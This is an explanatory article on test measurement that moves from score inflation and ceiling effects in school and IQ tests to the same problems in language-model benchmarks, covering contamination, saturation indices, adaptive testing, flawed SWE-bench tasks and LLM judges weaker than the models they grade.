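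A rough calculation suggests that the publishers' explanation could account for only part of the high scores. West Virginia's third graders scored at the 65th percentile on a test with norms from 1981. If school achievement had risen as fast as IQ, at 3 points a decade, an average pupil would have reached only the 55th percentile after six years. Other evidence shows little sign of a rise that fast. Average scores on the US military's verbal test, for example, fell from 50 in 1980 to 46.4 in 1986.

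Cannell also pointed to Arkansas and Oklahoma, which had just adopted a new test. Both scored at around the 60th percentile, although the test's norms were only a year old, too recent for ageing to matter much. According to Cannell, the reference sample had received no special preparation and included more special education pupils than schools normally tested. Every state that reused questions reported improvement, while the three that rotated their questions or tested different schools each year reported none.

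Three states are a small sample, and some of the argument is hard to disprove. Cannell predicted that scores would fall when a district changed tests. When West Virginia's scores did not fall, the explanation was that publishers had made the new tests easier. That explanation was based on a readability formula applied to the reading passages of two other tests.

*Comparing State and District Test Results to National Norms* (Linn, Graue and Sanders, 1990) suggested that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious, because results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to samples of pupils, did not support them. EBSCO's *Norm-Referenced Testing* cites the same work for the finding that scores typically rise the longer a test is in use. The Los Angeles Times' *New State Test Format Should Show Precisely How California Students Measure Up* gives an example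 of how this can happen, in which a teacher who has seen the test teaches the answer to 22 × 33 instead of two-digit multiplication.

### Bringing back the old test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, tested the explanation directly in a large, poor urban district. After 1986, the district had replaced its achievement test with one whose norms were seven years newer. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools.

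The district reported results as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 means the seventh month of third grade, and is the national average for third graders tested in spring. The table gives the median school's result in mathematics.

| Test and year | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990, original norms | 3.83 |
| Old test, 1990, newer norms | 3.7 |

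In the district's own results, its schools lost half a year when the test changed and then recovered. Yet when pupils took the old test again in 1990, they were four months behind the pupils of 1986. The original norms inflated even that result, which was another month or two lower against newer norms set within a year of the new test's. After this adjustment, the two tests still differed by six months in 1990, so outdated norms can't explain the gap. Much of it was probably specific to the test that the schools were preparing for.

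Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave 136 other pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions written to the same plan. These pupils averaged 4.8 in mathematics, compared with 4.9 on the official test a few weeks earlier. Effort therefore seems to have made little difference, although practice from taking the official test could have offset some loss of motivation.

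The pupils did equally well on the parallel form, which had fresh questions of the same type, and this also suggests that they had not just memorised answers. But much of their advantage disappeared on another multiple-choice test of the same subject. New questions in the familiar format would probably not have revealed the problem.

The evidence is less consistent in reading. Reading scores dropped by eight months when the test changed and never recovered. By 1990, the median school did about equally well on both tests once the researchers applied newer norms to the old one. These results were also preliminary and came from one grade in one district. Still, the mathematics results show that a second test of the same skill can reveal inflation that the official test can't.

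### When models have seen the questions

Benchmark questions can enter a model's training data by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text and most benchmarks are public (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

A common check is to reword the questions and see whether the score drops. A drop could mean that the model remembered the original wording, or only that its performance is sensitive to wording in general. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically, and lists this as a problem even for benchmarks that developers have kept out of training.

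An evaluator can separate these explanations by also rewording questions written after the model's training ended. Suppose the score falls by 12 points on the old questions and by 3 on the recent ones. Sensitivity to wording would account for about 3 points, leaving 9 that probably come from exposure. If the score falls by 12 on both sets, there is no sign of memorisation.

A model that passes this check may still have an inflated score. A developer can train a model on thousands of problems like those in a benchmark without including any of the actual questions. The model would then do well on a reworded version, just as the pupils in the district did well on the parallel form. Detecting this inflation takes a benchmark that tests the same skill in a different way.

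Scores can also rise because developers choose which results to publish, even if neither the models nor the questions change. Kearns notes that selective reporting by commercial developers has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. American schools raised their scores in a similar way when they left special education pupils out of testing.

### Questions that favour one family of models

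Models from the same developer share much of their design and training data, so a question may be easier for one family than for another of equal overall ability. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such questions in five benchmarks, using the answers of 1,823 to 5,000 models on each. They used the models' names to sort them into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

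They first used each model's overall pattern of answers, but not its family, to predict its chance of answering each question. Then they measured how far each family departed from those predictions on each question. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty, and rescored the models on them. The models they scored always came from different owners than the models they used to select the questions.

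The overall rankings hardly changed, but models with close scores often swapped places. Among models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 percent of pairs swapped places on four of the five benchmarks. Random selections of the same number of questions reversed only 11 to 25 percent of such pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, both methods reversed about a third of these pairs. Pairs from the same family also swapped more often than under random selection, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

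The drifting questions in the French tests had an obvious feature in common, but Zheng and Yang found no such feature in the questions that strongly depended on family. Two language models labelled the content of 250 pairs of questions, each pair containing one that strongly depended on family and one that did not. No type of content reliably distinguished them, so a developer probably couldn't find the problem questions by reading through the benchmark. The differences also don't prove that those questions are unfair, because one family may really be better at some skill that the researchers' adjustment for ability missed.

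Research on whether questions stay equally hard from one generation of models to the next has barely begun. Zheng and Yang list one study devoted to it, a 2026 course project at Stanford by Keao Xu, and note that Xu did not validate the results on held-out models. Developers therefore have little evidence for assuming that a question was as hard for last year's models as it is for this year's.

### Few models, and many of them related

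The statistical tests for drift assume many test takers, drawn independently from a defined population. If about half of each cohort answers a question correctly, the margin of error on the difference between their success rates is about 4 percentage points with 1,000 people in each cohort. With 20 models in each, it is 31 points, so a large drift could easily go unnoticed. Some studies use even fewer models, such as *Lost in Benchmarks?*, which analyses 41,871 questions using the answers of 12.

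Public leaderboards offer larger numbers, but many of their entries are modified copies of the same few models. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that who had contributed a model explained more of the variation in rank than its architecture did. A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information such copies can cost. If n models fall into groups of m, and results within a group correlate at ρ, they carry about as much information as

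n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated models. For 4,000 models in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.5, that is only 381.

Benchmark questions also overlap. Item response models normally assume that, among test takers of the same ability, success on one question doesn't predict success on another. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark questions violate this assumption. A benchmark of 1,000 questions can therefore measure ability much less precisely than 1,000 independent questions would.

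Ability is also hard to define well enough to match models on it. Kearns found that when researchers apply the usual factor models to benchmark scores, the main "ability" that emerges largely reflects model size. Matching an old model and a new one on total score may therefore pair a large old model with a small new one. If the larger model is better at recalling facts and the smaller one is better at reasoning, some questions will appear to have drifted only because the models have different strengths.

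The last problem is that leaderboards don't represent any defined population, and larger samples don't solve it. The publisher of the WAIS-5 could match its sample to the census, but a leaderboard contains whatever models people chose to upload. Zheng and Yang partly addressed this by limiting how many models each owner could contribute and by repeating the analysis without each model family in turn. Their main result held on the same four benchmarks. These precautions show whether one owner or family is responsible for a result, but they don't make the uploads a random sample.

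A developer who has kept an old model can test it again exactly as it was, which no one can do with the third graders of 1986. For the assistant whose average rose from 6.8 in March to 7.4 in September, the company can write new questions that neither version could have seen, give them to both versions, and have the same judge grade all the answers. If the September version leads by 0.6 on the old questions but by only 0.2 on the new ones, most of the apparent gain is specific to the old questions.

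The new questions should be about as hard for the March version as the old ones were, because a very easy or very hard set would shrink the difference between the versions' scores. The March version may also have seen some of the old questions, which would have inflated its original score too. Comparing the versions on the new questions avoids that problem, but the company can do this only if it keeps the March version after September.

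## Finding the ceiling of a test

New questions can distinguish two versions of an assistant only if the better version still gets some wrong. A test loses precision well before anyone scores 100 percent, and the Rasch model shows how quickly this happens.

### How precision falls

Suppose two test takers differ by half a unit of ability and answer 100 questions of difficulty 0. If their abilities are 0 and 0.5, they can expect 50 and 62 correct answers. If their abilities are 3 and 3.5, they can expect about 95 and 97, so the same difference in ability produces a gap of two answers instead of twelve. Chance variation in scores also shrinks near the top, but more slowly, with the standard deviation falling only from 5 answers to 2.1.

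Statisticians combine the two effects in a quantity called information. For a single question, it is the squared slope of the success curve divided by the variance of the answer. In the Rasch model the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so

information = P(1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires a total of 25.

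| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information per question | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

When a test taker's ability is three units above the difficulty of the questions, the test needs about 5.5 times as many questions as a well-matched test to measure that ability equally precisely, even though the test taker still gets one in twenty wrong.

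Most real tests mix easy and hard questions, so they reach their ceiling gradually, as more questions stop distinguishing between test-takers. A simple check is to count the questions that every model gets right. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave 433 engineering questions to four models in two languages. All eight runs were correct on 209 questions and wrong on 28, which leaves 196 that separate the runs.

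Those 196 questions may not resemble the whole exam. Accuracy was lowest in electronics, where every question includes a figure and two of the models scored 53 and 58 percent. In several subjects with mostly text questions, all the models scored between 80 and 87 percent. The samples for each subject are small, but the ranking of these models probably depends more on how well they read figures than you would expect from the exam's title.

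### What ceilings do to conclusions about people

Suppose two teachers' pupils all gain one unit of ability in a year. The first class starts at 0 and the second at 3, and every question on the test has a difficulty of 0. The first class's average score rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the second's from 95 to 98. Judging by these gains, the second teacher would seem about an eighth as successful as the first.

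How much a ceiling matters depends on how low it is. In *Value Added to What?*, Koedel and Betts (2010) found that ceilings hardly affected estimates of teachers' effectiveness over a wide range of severity. The estimates changed substantially only when the ceiling was nearly as low as that of a minimum-competency test, which most pupils are supposed to pass.

A ceiling can also confuse the study of generational change. Wainig (2024), in *Cross-sectional assessment of the Flynn effect*, gave 157 German-speaking adults a figure reasoning test and its two supplements, vocabulary and number series, and calculated their IQs from both the 1977 and the 2015 norms. On figure reasoning, the participants averaged 3.6 points lower on the newer norms, which implies a gain of about one point a decade. But they averaged 2.3 points higher on the newer norms for number series and 1.0 point higher for vocabulary,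 which, taken at face value, implies that performance on both had fallen.

Wainig suspected a ceiling effect. In the sample, 19.1 percent of participants got full marks on number series and 13.4 percent did on vocabulary. The supplements' 1977 norms stopped at about age 15, but the participants' average age was 29. Full marks on number series converted to an IQ of 123 on the old norms and 126 on the new ones. Wainig concluded that the true trend might have been flat or even slightly upward.

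The full marks alone are unlikely to have reversed the result. The 127 participants without full marks on number series still averaged about 2.2 points more on the newer norms, so the 30 with full marks would have had to score about 9 points less to bring the overall difference to zero. Comparing adults with teenagers may have distorted the other scores too, and the participants, whom Wainig recruited through acquaintances, were already above average.

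The study also gives a reason to count full marks directly. Wainig cites a rule of thumb that fewer than 10 percent of people normally reach a test's maximum score if it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The vocabulary test just met that condition on the old norms, yet more than 13 percent of participants reached the maximum.

### Raising the ceiling of a human test

A publisher can try to raise a test's ceiling by adding harder questions. The publisher of the German test tried this when revising the figure reasoning part, which grew from 92 questions to 101. The test's developer described the replacement questions as harder. Wainig compared them with the questions they replaced and found them harder in three of the four subtests but easier in the fourth. Publishers therefore have to try new questions on people before assuming the questions will raise the ceiling.

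An examiner can also use a test meant for older pupils. A ten-year-old who gets nearly everything right on the usual test may get half the questions right on one for fourteen-year-olds, and those questions give far more information about the child's ability. But the norms for that test describe fourteen-year-olds, so the examiner needs results from other ten-year-olds who took it. The child may also fail some questions only because they haven't been taught the material yet.

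Extended norms keep the same questions but extend the table that converts raw scores to IQs beyond its usual top score. This helps when the ordinary table gives several high raw scores the same IQ, but it can't separate two people who both got full marks. The extra scores also rest on very little data. The WAIS-5 was normed on 2,020 people. In a sample that size, a bell curve predicts about three people with an IQ of 145 or more and probably nobody at 160, so a publisher who extends the table to 160 is extrapolating.

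Adaptive testing chooses the questions for each person. A computer starts with a question of medium difficulty, estimates the person's ability from the answer, and picks the question that is most informative at that ability level. It repeats this until the estimate's standard error is small enough. Strong test takers soon stop getting easy questions, so the test can be short and precise. They still hit a ceiling if the question bank has no questions hard enough for them.

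### When the best models are tied

AI developers also turn to harder questions when scores bunch at the top, which can make differences between models reappear. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a science benchmark on which Claude Opus scored 91.3 percent and Qwen Plus 90.4. On the harder SuperGPQA, the gap was over 20 percent. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models that scored 94.8 and 94.9 percent on an older materials science test differed by 18.7 points on a new one. A new benchmark may also test different skills (SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines), so these gaps don't prove that the earlier ties came only from a ceiling.

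Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common such ties are across 60 text benchmarks. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce. If those models score s₁ and s₅ on a benchmark of n questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit a benchmark gets for its size. At 1 every question counts fully, and at the default of 0.5 the formula uses the square root of the number of questions. The index is then

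S = e^(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

It equals 1 when the five best models are exactly tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and very highly saturated at 0.9 or above.

Take a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 94 percent and the fifth-best 92.

| | Default (α = 0.5) | Full size (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
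| Questions counted | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the difference | 8.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Gap divided by standard error (R) | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Saturation index (S) | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| Label | very high | low |

The scores are the same in both columns, so the label depends entirely on how much the evaluator trusts a large test. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. For scores at this level on 400 questions, a benchmark counts as highly saturated under the default setting when its top five models are within 4.8 points of each other, but at full size they would have to be within 1.1 points.

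In the study, changing α from 0.5 to 1 largely preserved the order of the benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3 percent kept the same label. The index is therefore better for finding which of several benchmarks is closest to its ceiling than for deciding whether any one of them has reached it. The label "Low" can also mislead, because at full size the two-point gap in the example is still within the range that chance would often produce.

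No value of α is obviously correct. Counting every question in full (α = 1) would be right if the questions were independent, but Hardy and colleagues found that benchmark questions often overlap. Akhtar and colleagues chose 0.5 to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This is a severe discount, since it counts 400 questions as 20, and they did not estimate it from the overlap between questions.

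An evaluator who has the individual answers can avoid some of the problem by comparing the two models question by question, because the formula treats them as if they had taken separate tests. Suppose the models in the example disagree on only 16 questions, and the better model gets 12 of them right while the other gets 4. The gap is 8 questions, with a standard error of about 4. The formula at full size gives a standard error of about 7 questions, so the direct comparison provides much stronger evidence of a real difference. The direct comparison still treats the questions as independent.

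### Which benchmarks saturate

At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were very highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues identify age and test size as the most consistent predictors of saturation.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is modest. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were highly saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. Without adjusting for other factors, this trend was not statistically significant, but age predicted saturation more consistently in a model that included them. More generations of better models have been tested on older benchmarks, and developers have also had longer to optimise for them. The study can't separate these two effects.

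Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the same scores of 94 and 92 percent came from 40,000 questions instead of 400, the default index would fall from 0.94 to 0.54. More questions improve precision, so the advice to write larger tests is sound. But the formula would rate large benchmarks as less saturated even if their extra questions were near-copies of one another.

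Keeping the test questions private gave no detectable protection against saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7 to 93 percent. Private questions can prevent leaks, but models can still improve until the questions are too easy.

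Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age. Using open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable at first, but they were on average 16 months younger than the English-only ones.

A benchmark can have a high saturation index even when models haven't mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only for a tie near the highest score a benchmark allows, and call a tie on its own "stagnation". But their index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so five models tied at 60 percent look just as saturated as five tied at 99 percent.

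Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different kinds of task and found both patterns. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were highly saturated with top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the low writing scores to ambiguity, since no model can predict which of several good answers a reader would prefer. Flawed grading may also hold scores down. Even in physics, where answers are far less ambiguous, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that wrong answer keys and other flaws had lowered scores on all six benchmarks it audited.

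### Asking more than once

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question, so a model that always succeeds on 90% of the questions and always fails the rest scores the same as one that has a 90% chance of succeeding on each question. A user who needs a routine task done every day would notice the difference, because the second model would fail at it about one day in ten.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Among 18 models, the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

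Much of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its failures are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time. The stricter score also widens gaps near the top of the scale, so models that score 96 and 98 percent on single answers would score about 85 and 92 percent. But it widens chance errors too, so rescoring the same answers can't make the comparison more certain. Extra attempts and variants can, because they provide new data.

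Kelly and colleagues started each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, to avoid questions that were already too easy. This puts those five models at some disadvantage on the finished test, because the researchers selected questions partly for those models' mistakes. Of the remaining wrong answers, 73 percent involved visual perception, so near the top of the scale this general reliability test largely measures visual perception.

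When failures follow a pattern, repeated runs can reveal a specific, fixable fault that an average score would hide. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. GPT-4o had the fifth-best average, but its worst-case score was zero. In nine runs of a task that involved removing duplicate records, it succeeded completely four times and failed completely five times. Another 30 runs showed that it failed when it kept requesting page 0 of the data, which was the wrong number. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it tried another number and failed in all 16 in which it didn't.

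### Choosing questions for each model

Adaptive testing works for models much as it does for people. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the properties of each question from the answers of 102 models. They used a version of item response theory in which a question's information is a²P(1 − P), where a measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak models and P is the probability that a model answers it correctly. Their program then gave each new model the questions that were most informative at its current ability estimate.

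One study tested adaptive question selection on models in training, whose ability should rise steadily. Over the last 30 percent of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fluctuated around the same level. With 500 adaptively chosen questions, its estimated ability kept rising. HellaSwag still contained questions that could measure the improvement, but the random sample had too many easy ones for accuracy to show it.

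Adaptive testing also saves money because it uses fewer questions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, needed only 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions to estimate ability to within 0.157 units, on average, of the estimate from their whole bank. They had first discarded questions that more than 95 percent of models answered correctly. But the shorter test can't have a higher ceiling than the bank it draws from.

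Li and colleagues also found that models with identical accuracy could have noticeably different abilities. This result depends on their statistical model, which weights some questions more than others and allows for lucky guesses. Under the Rasch model, two test takers with the same number of correct answers to the same questions always get the same ability estimate.

The method is weakest on the hardest questions in the bank. As Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, questions that none of the original models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, because the data show no difference between them. A better model will quickly reach those questions, and the program then has no basis for choosing among them. Their solution is to update the difficulty estimates regularly with answers from newer models.

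### Generating harder questions

Wang and colleagues add questions when a model is too strong for the existing question bank. One of their tests measures how well a model follows instructions. Each question combines a request with constraints, such as length, that software can check. Nine reference models answered every question up to 40 times, which established the questions' difficulties on a Rasch scale. The reference models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96 on that scale.

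When a new model falls outside that range, a search program tries different combinations of requests and constraints. It adds constraints if the model succeeds too often and removes them if the model fails too often. The program keeps the questions on which the model succeeds about half the time, because these give the most information about its ability. The reference models then answer the new questions, and their results are used to place those questions on the existing scale.

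Falcon-H1R-7B, a small reasoning model, had an estimated ability of 1.38 on the original questions. After the researchers added 49 new questions, the estimate rose to 1.76, which raises the model's expected success rate on a question of difficulty 1 from 59 to 68 percent. The 0.38 rise in estimated ability is more than ten times the stated standard error of about 0.03. That standard error is correct only if the Rasch model fits and the question difficulties are exactly right, and it can badly understate the real uncertainty near the edge of a test.

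The method can extend the scale only a little at a time. By the Rasch formula, the best reference model would answer a question of difficulty 1.76 correctly about 31 percent of the time, which is enough to estimate its difficulty. At a difficulty of 5, it would do so less than 2 percent of the time, and the weaker reference models would hardly ever succeed. Evaluators would need stronger reference models to estimate the difficulty of such questions. Adding constraints may also gradually turn a test of following instructions into a test of handling many constraints at once.

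### Running out of hard tasks

Many valuable tasks take people days and have no simple answer that software can check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Estimating it requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, its horizon is an extrapolation.

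*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon of public models has reached as much as 27 hours and doubles about every 3.6 months. If METR had three people attempt each of 50 tasks at that horizon, the work would take about 4,000 hours, or two years full-time. At that rate of growth, the horizon increases about tenfold in a year, so an equivalent test for the best models a year later would take twenty years.

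METR has responded with harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work and some estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Using estimates means people don't have to complete every task, but any error in the estimates carries over into the time horizon.

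An examiner who runs out of questions for a bright child can use a test written for older pupils, whose teachers know the answers. Evaluators of the strongest models increasingly have no more capable group whose tests they can borrow, and may struggle even to find people who can check the models' work. Models might eventually write the harder tests, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

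## Finding the ceiling of a grader

Whoever writes the answer key for a school test nearly always knows more than the pupils, but automatic graders of AI systems often lack this advantage. A strong model may answer correctly where the answer key is wrong, or solve a programming task in a way the tests don't allow for, and an LLM judge may be less capable than the model it grades. The grader then has its own ceiling, which harder questions can't raise and may lower, because they are also harder to mark.

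### Wrong keys and a perfect score

If the key is wrong on a share e of a benchmark's questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e. With 5 percent of the key wrong, that model scores 95 percent. A model that scores 94 percent is already right about 99 percent of the time, though its developer may think there are six points left to gain. A model that scores 97 percent must have given some of the key's wrong answers, either because it made the same mistakes as the key's author or because the key was in its training data.

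Graders can also err in the other direction, by accepting wrong answers. Let b be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, p the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and q the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The model's score is then

score = b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − q)

The table shows the result for a grader that accepts 85 percent of correct answers and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones.

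| Answers really correct | Score |
|---|---|
| 40% | 40.0% |
| 70% | 62.5% |
| 95% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 85.0% |

For the weakest model, the wrong answers the grader accepts and the right answers it rejects cancel out, so the score is exactly right. Better models give fewer wrong answers for it to accept and more right answers for it to reject, so their scores fall further below their true accuracy even though the grader hasn't changed. A developer who checked the grader only on weak models would have found no bias.

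### The tests behind SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a 2023 benchmark made from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to change the code. The change counts as correct only if it passes all of the software tests, which the model never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the others check that everything else still works.

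Many of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each one. OpenAI released the 500 tasks it kept as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and for more than a year it was a standard measure of programming ability. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that has run the benchmark itself, reports 93 reviewers and cites an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks still contained errors.

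By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

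They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of programs take account of Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One mathematics task described a single fault in a function, but its tests came from a programmer's change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the fault described and failed the tests for the other two.

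The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500, which is still well above the earlier estimate. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, less than three points above the best score at the time. This is only a rough ceiling, since the engineers judged the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible" and a model can sometimes guess what a test checks for.

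A model can also remember what a test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew of the parameter from the project's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Near the grader's ceiling, then, a higher score may reflect exposure to the reference solution more than programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

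### Tests that are too strict or too lenient

OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1 percent).

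A model could score 80 percent even if about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers named tests that check too little as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1 percent. A count of broken tasks therefore doesn't give the ceiling by itself, since it combines tests so strict that they lower a perfect model's score with tests so lenient that they raise the scores of imperfect ones.

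The benchmark's developer, Scale AI, later repaired it with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, and that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The instructions had to state every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, without giving away how the reference solution worked. When engineers rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. The task returned to the benchmark only if that solution passed.

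The most common fault was in the grading software and had little to do with programming skill. On 253 tasks, for instance, the software ran the tests for an entire project instead of the relevant part, and sometimes ran out of memory or time. The next most common fault was an unstated requirement. One task required using a folder's name as a fallback. Two of the AI systems followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample".

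Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4 percent on the 642 tasks that remained. The rise from 80.3 percent can't all be credited to the repairs, because the earlier score predates the newest models and the new instructions tell a model more. Still, Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so it is unlikely that the old failures reflected a general limit on what models could do. The repairs also showed that the test was nearly saturated, so Dan and colleagues released a separate set of 51 harder tasks.

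Making lenient tests stricter can cause them to reject correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified by covering code that the existing tests never reached and by generating plausible but wrong solutions for the new tests to reject. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, or about 20 percent, according to a review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). All 30 of the leading systems changed rank, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026). Before computing these results, the researchers inspected their new tests and corrected those for 53 of the 500 tasks, which had required details specific to the reference solution.

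A developer can measure both errors by keeping a collection of known correct solutions and a collection of known wrong ones for each task. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) does this for 619 tasks and reports the share of correct solutions that a set of tests accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, which are p and q in the formula above. Its strictest measure counts a task only if the tests reproduce the original fault, accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. The correct solutions should vary as much as possible, because near-copies of the reference would not expose tests that are too strict.

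### A judge that knows less than the model

An LLM judge without a reference answer has to work out the correct answer itself. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. It then grades two other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A is right on the same 80 questions and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more.

| Questions | Judge | Model A | Model B | Judge's mark for A | Judge's mark for B |
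|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | right | right | right | correct | correct |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | correct | wrong |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | correct | correct |

A's true score is 85 and B's is 95, but the judge gives A 95 and B 85. B loses a point every time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal occurs whenever each question has two possible answers and the models are right wherever the judge is right. The judge then ranks the models in reverse order of accuracy. With more than two options, a model and the judge can both be wrong and still disagree, which weakens the effect. In the example, if their answers match a third of the time when both are wrong, A scores 85 and B about 82, so the order is still wrong but the gap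 is smaller.

Real models are rarely right on everything the judge gets right, though the researchers cite evidence that better classifiers come close. They illustrated the problem on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-4, which answers 84 percent of it correctly, judged Claude Sonnet and invented models made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. It badly scrambled their order. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B (79 percent correct) judged the ten models that led a public MMLU leaderboard in July 2024. It changed their order considerably but did not fully reverse it.

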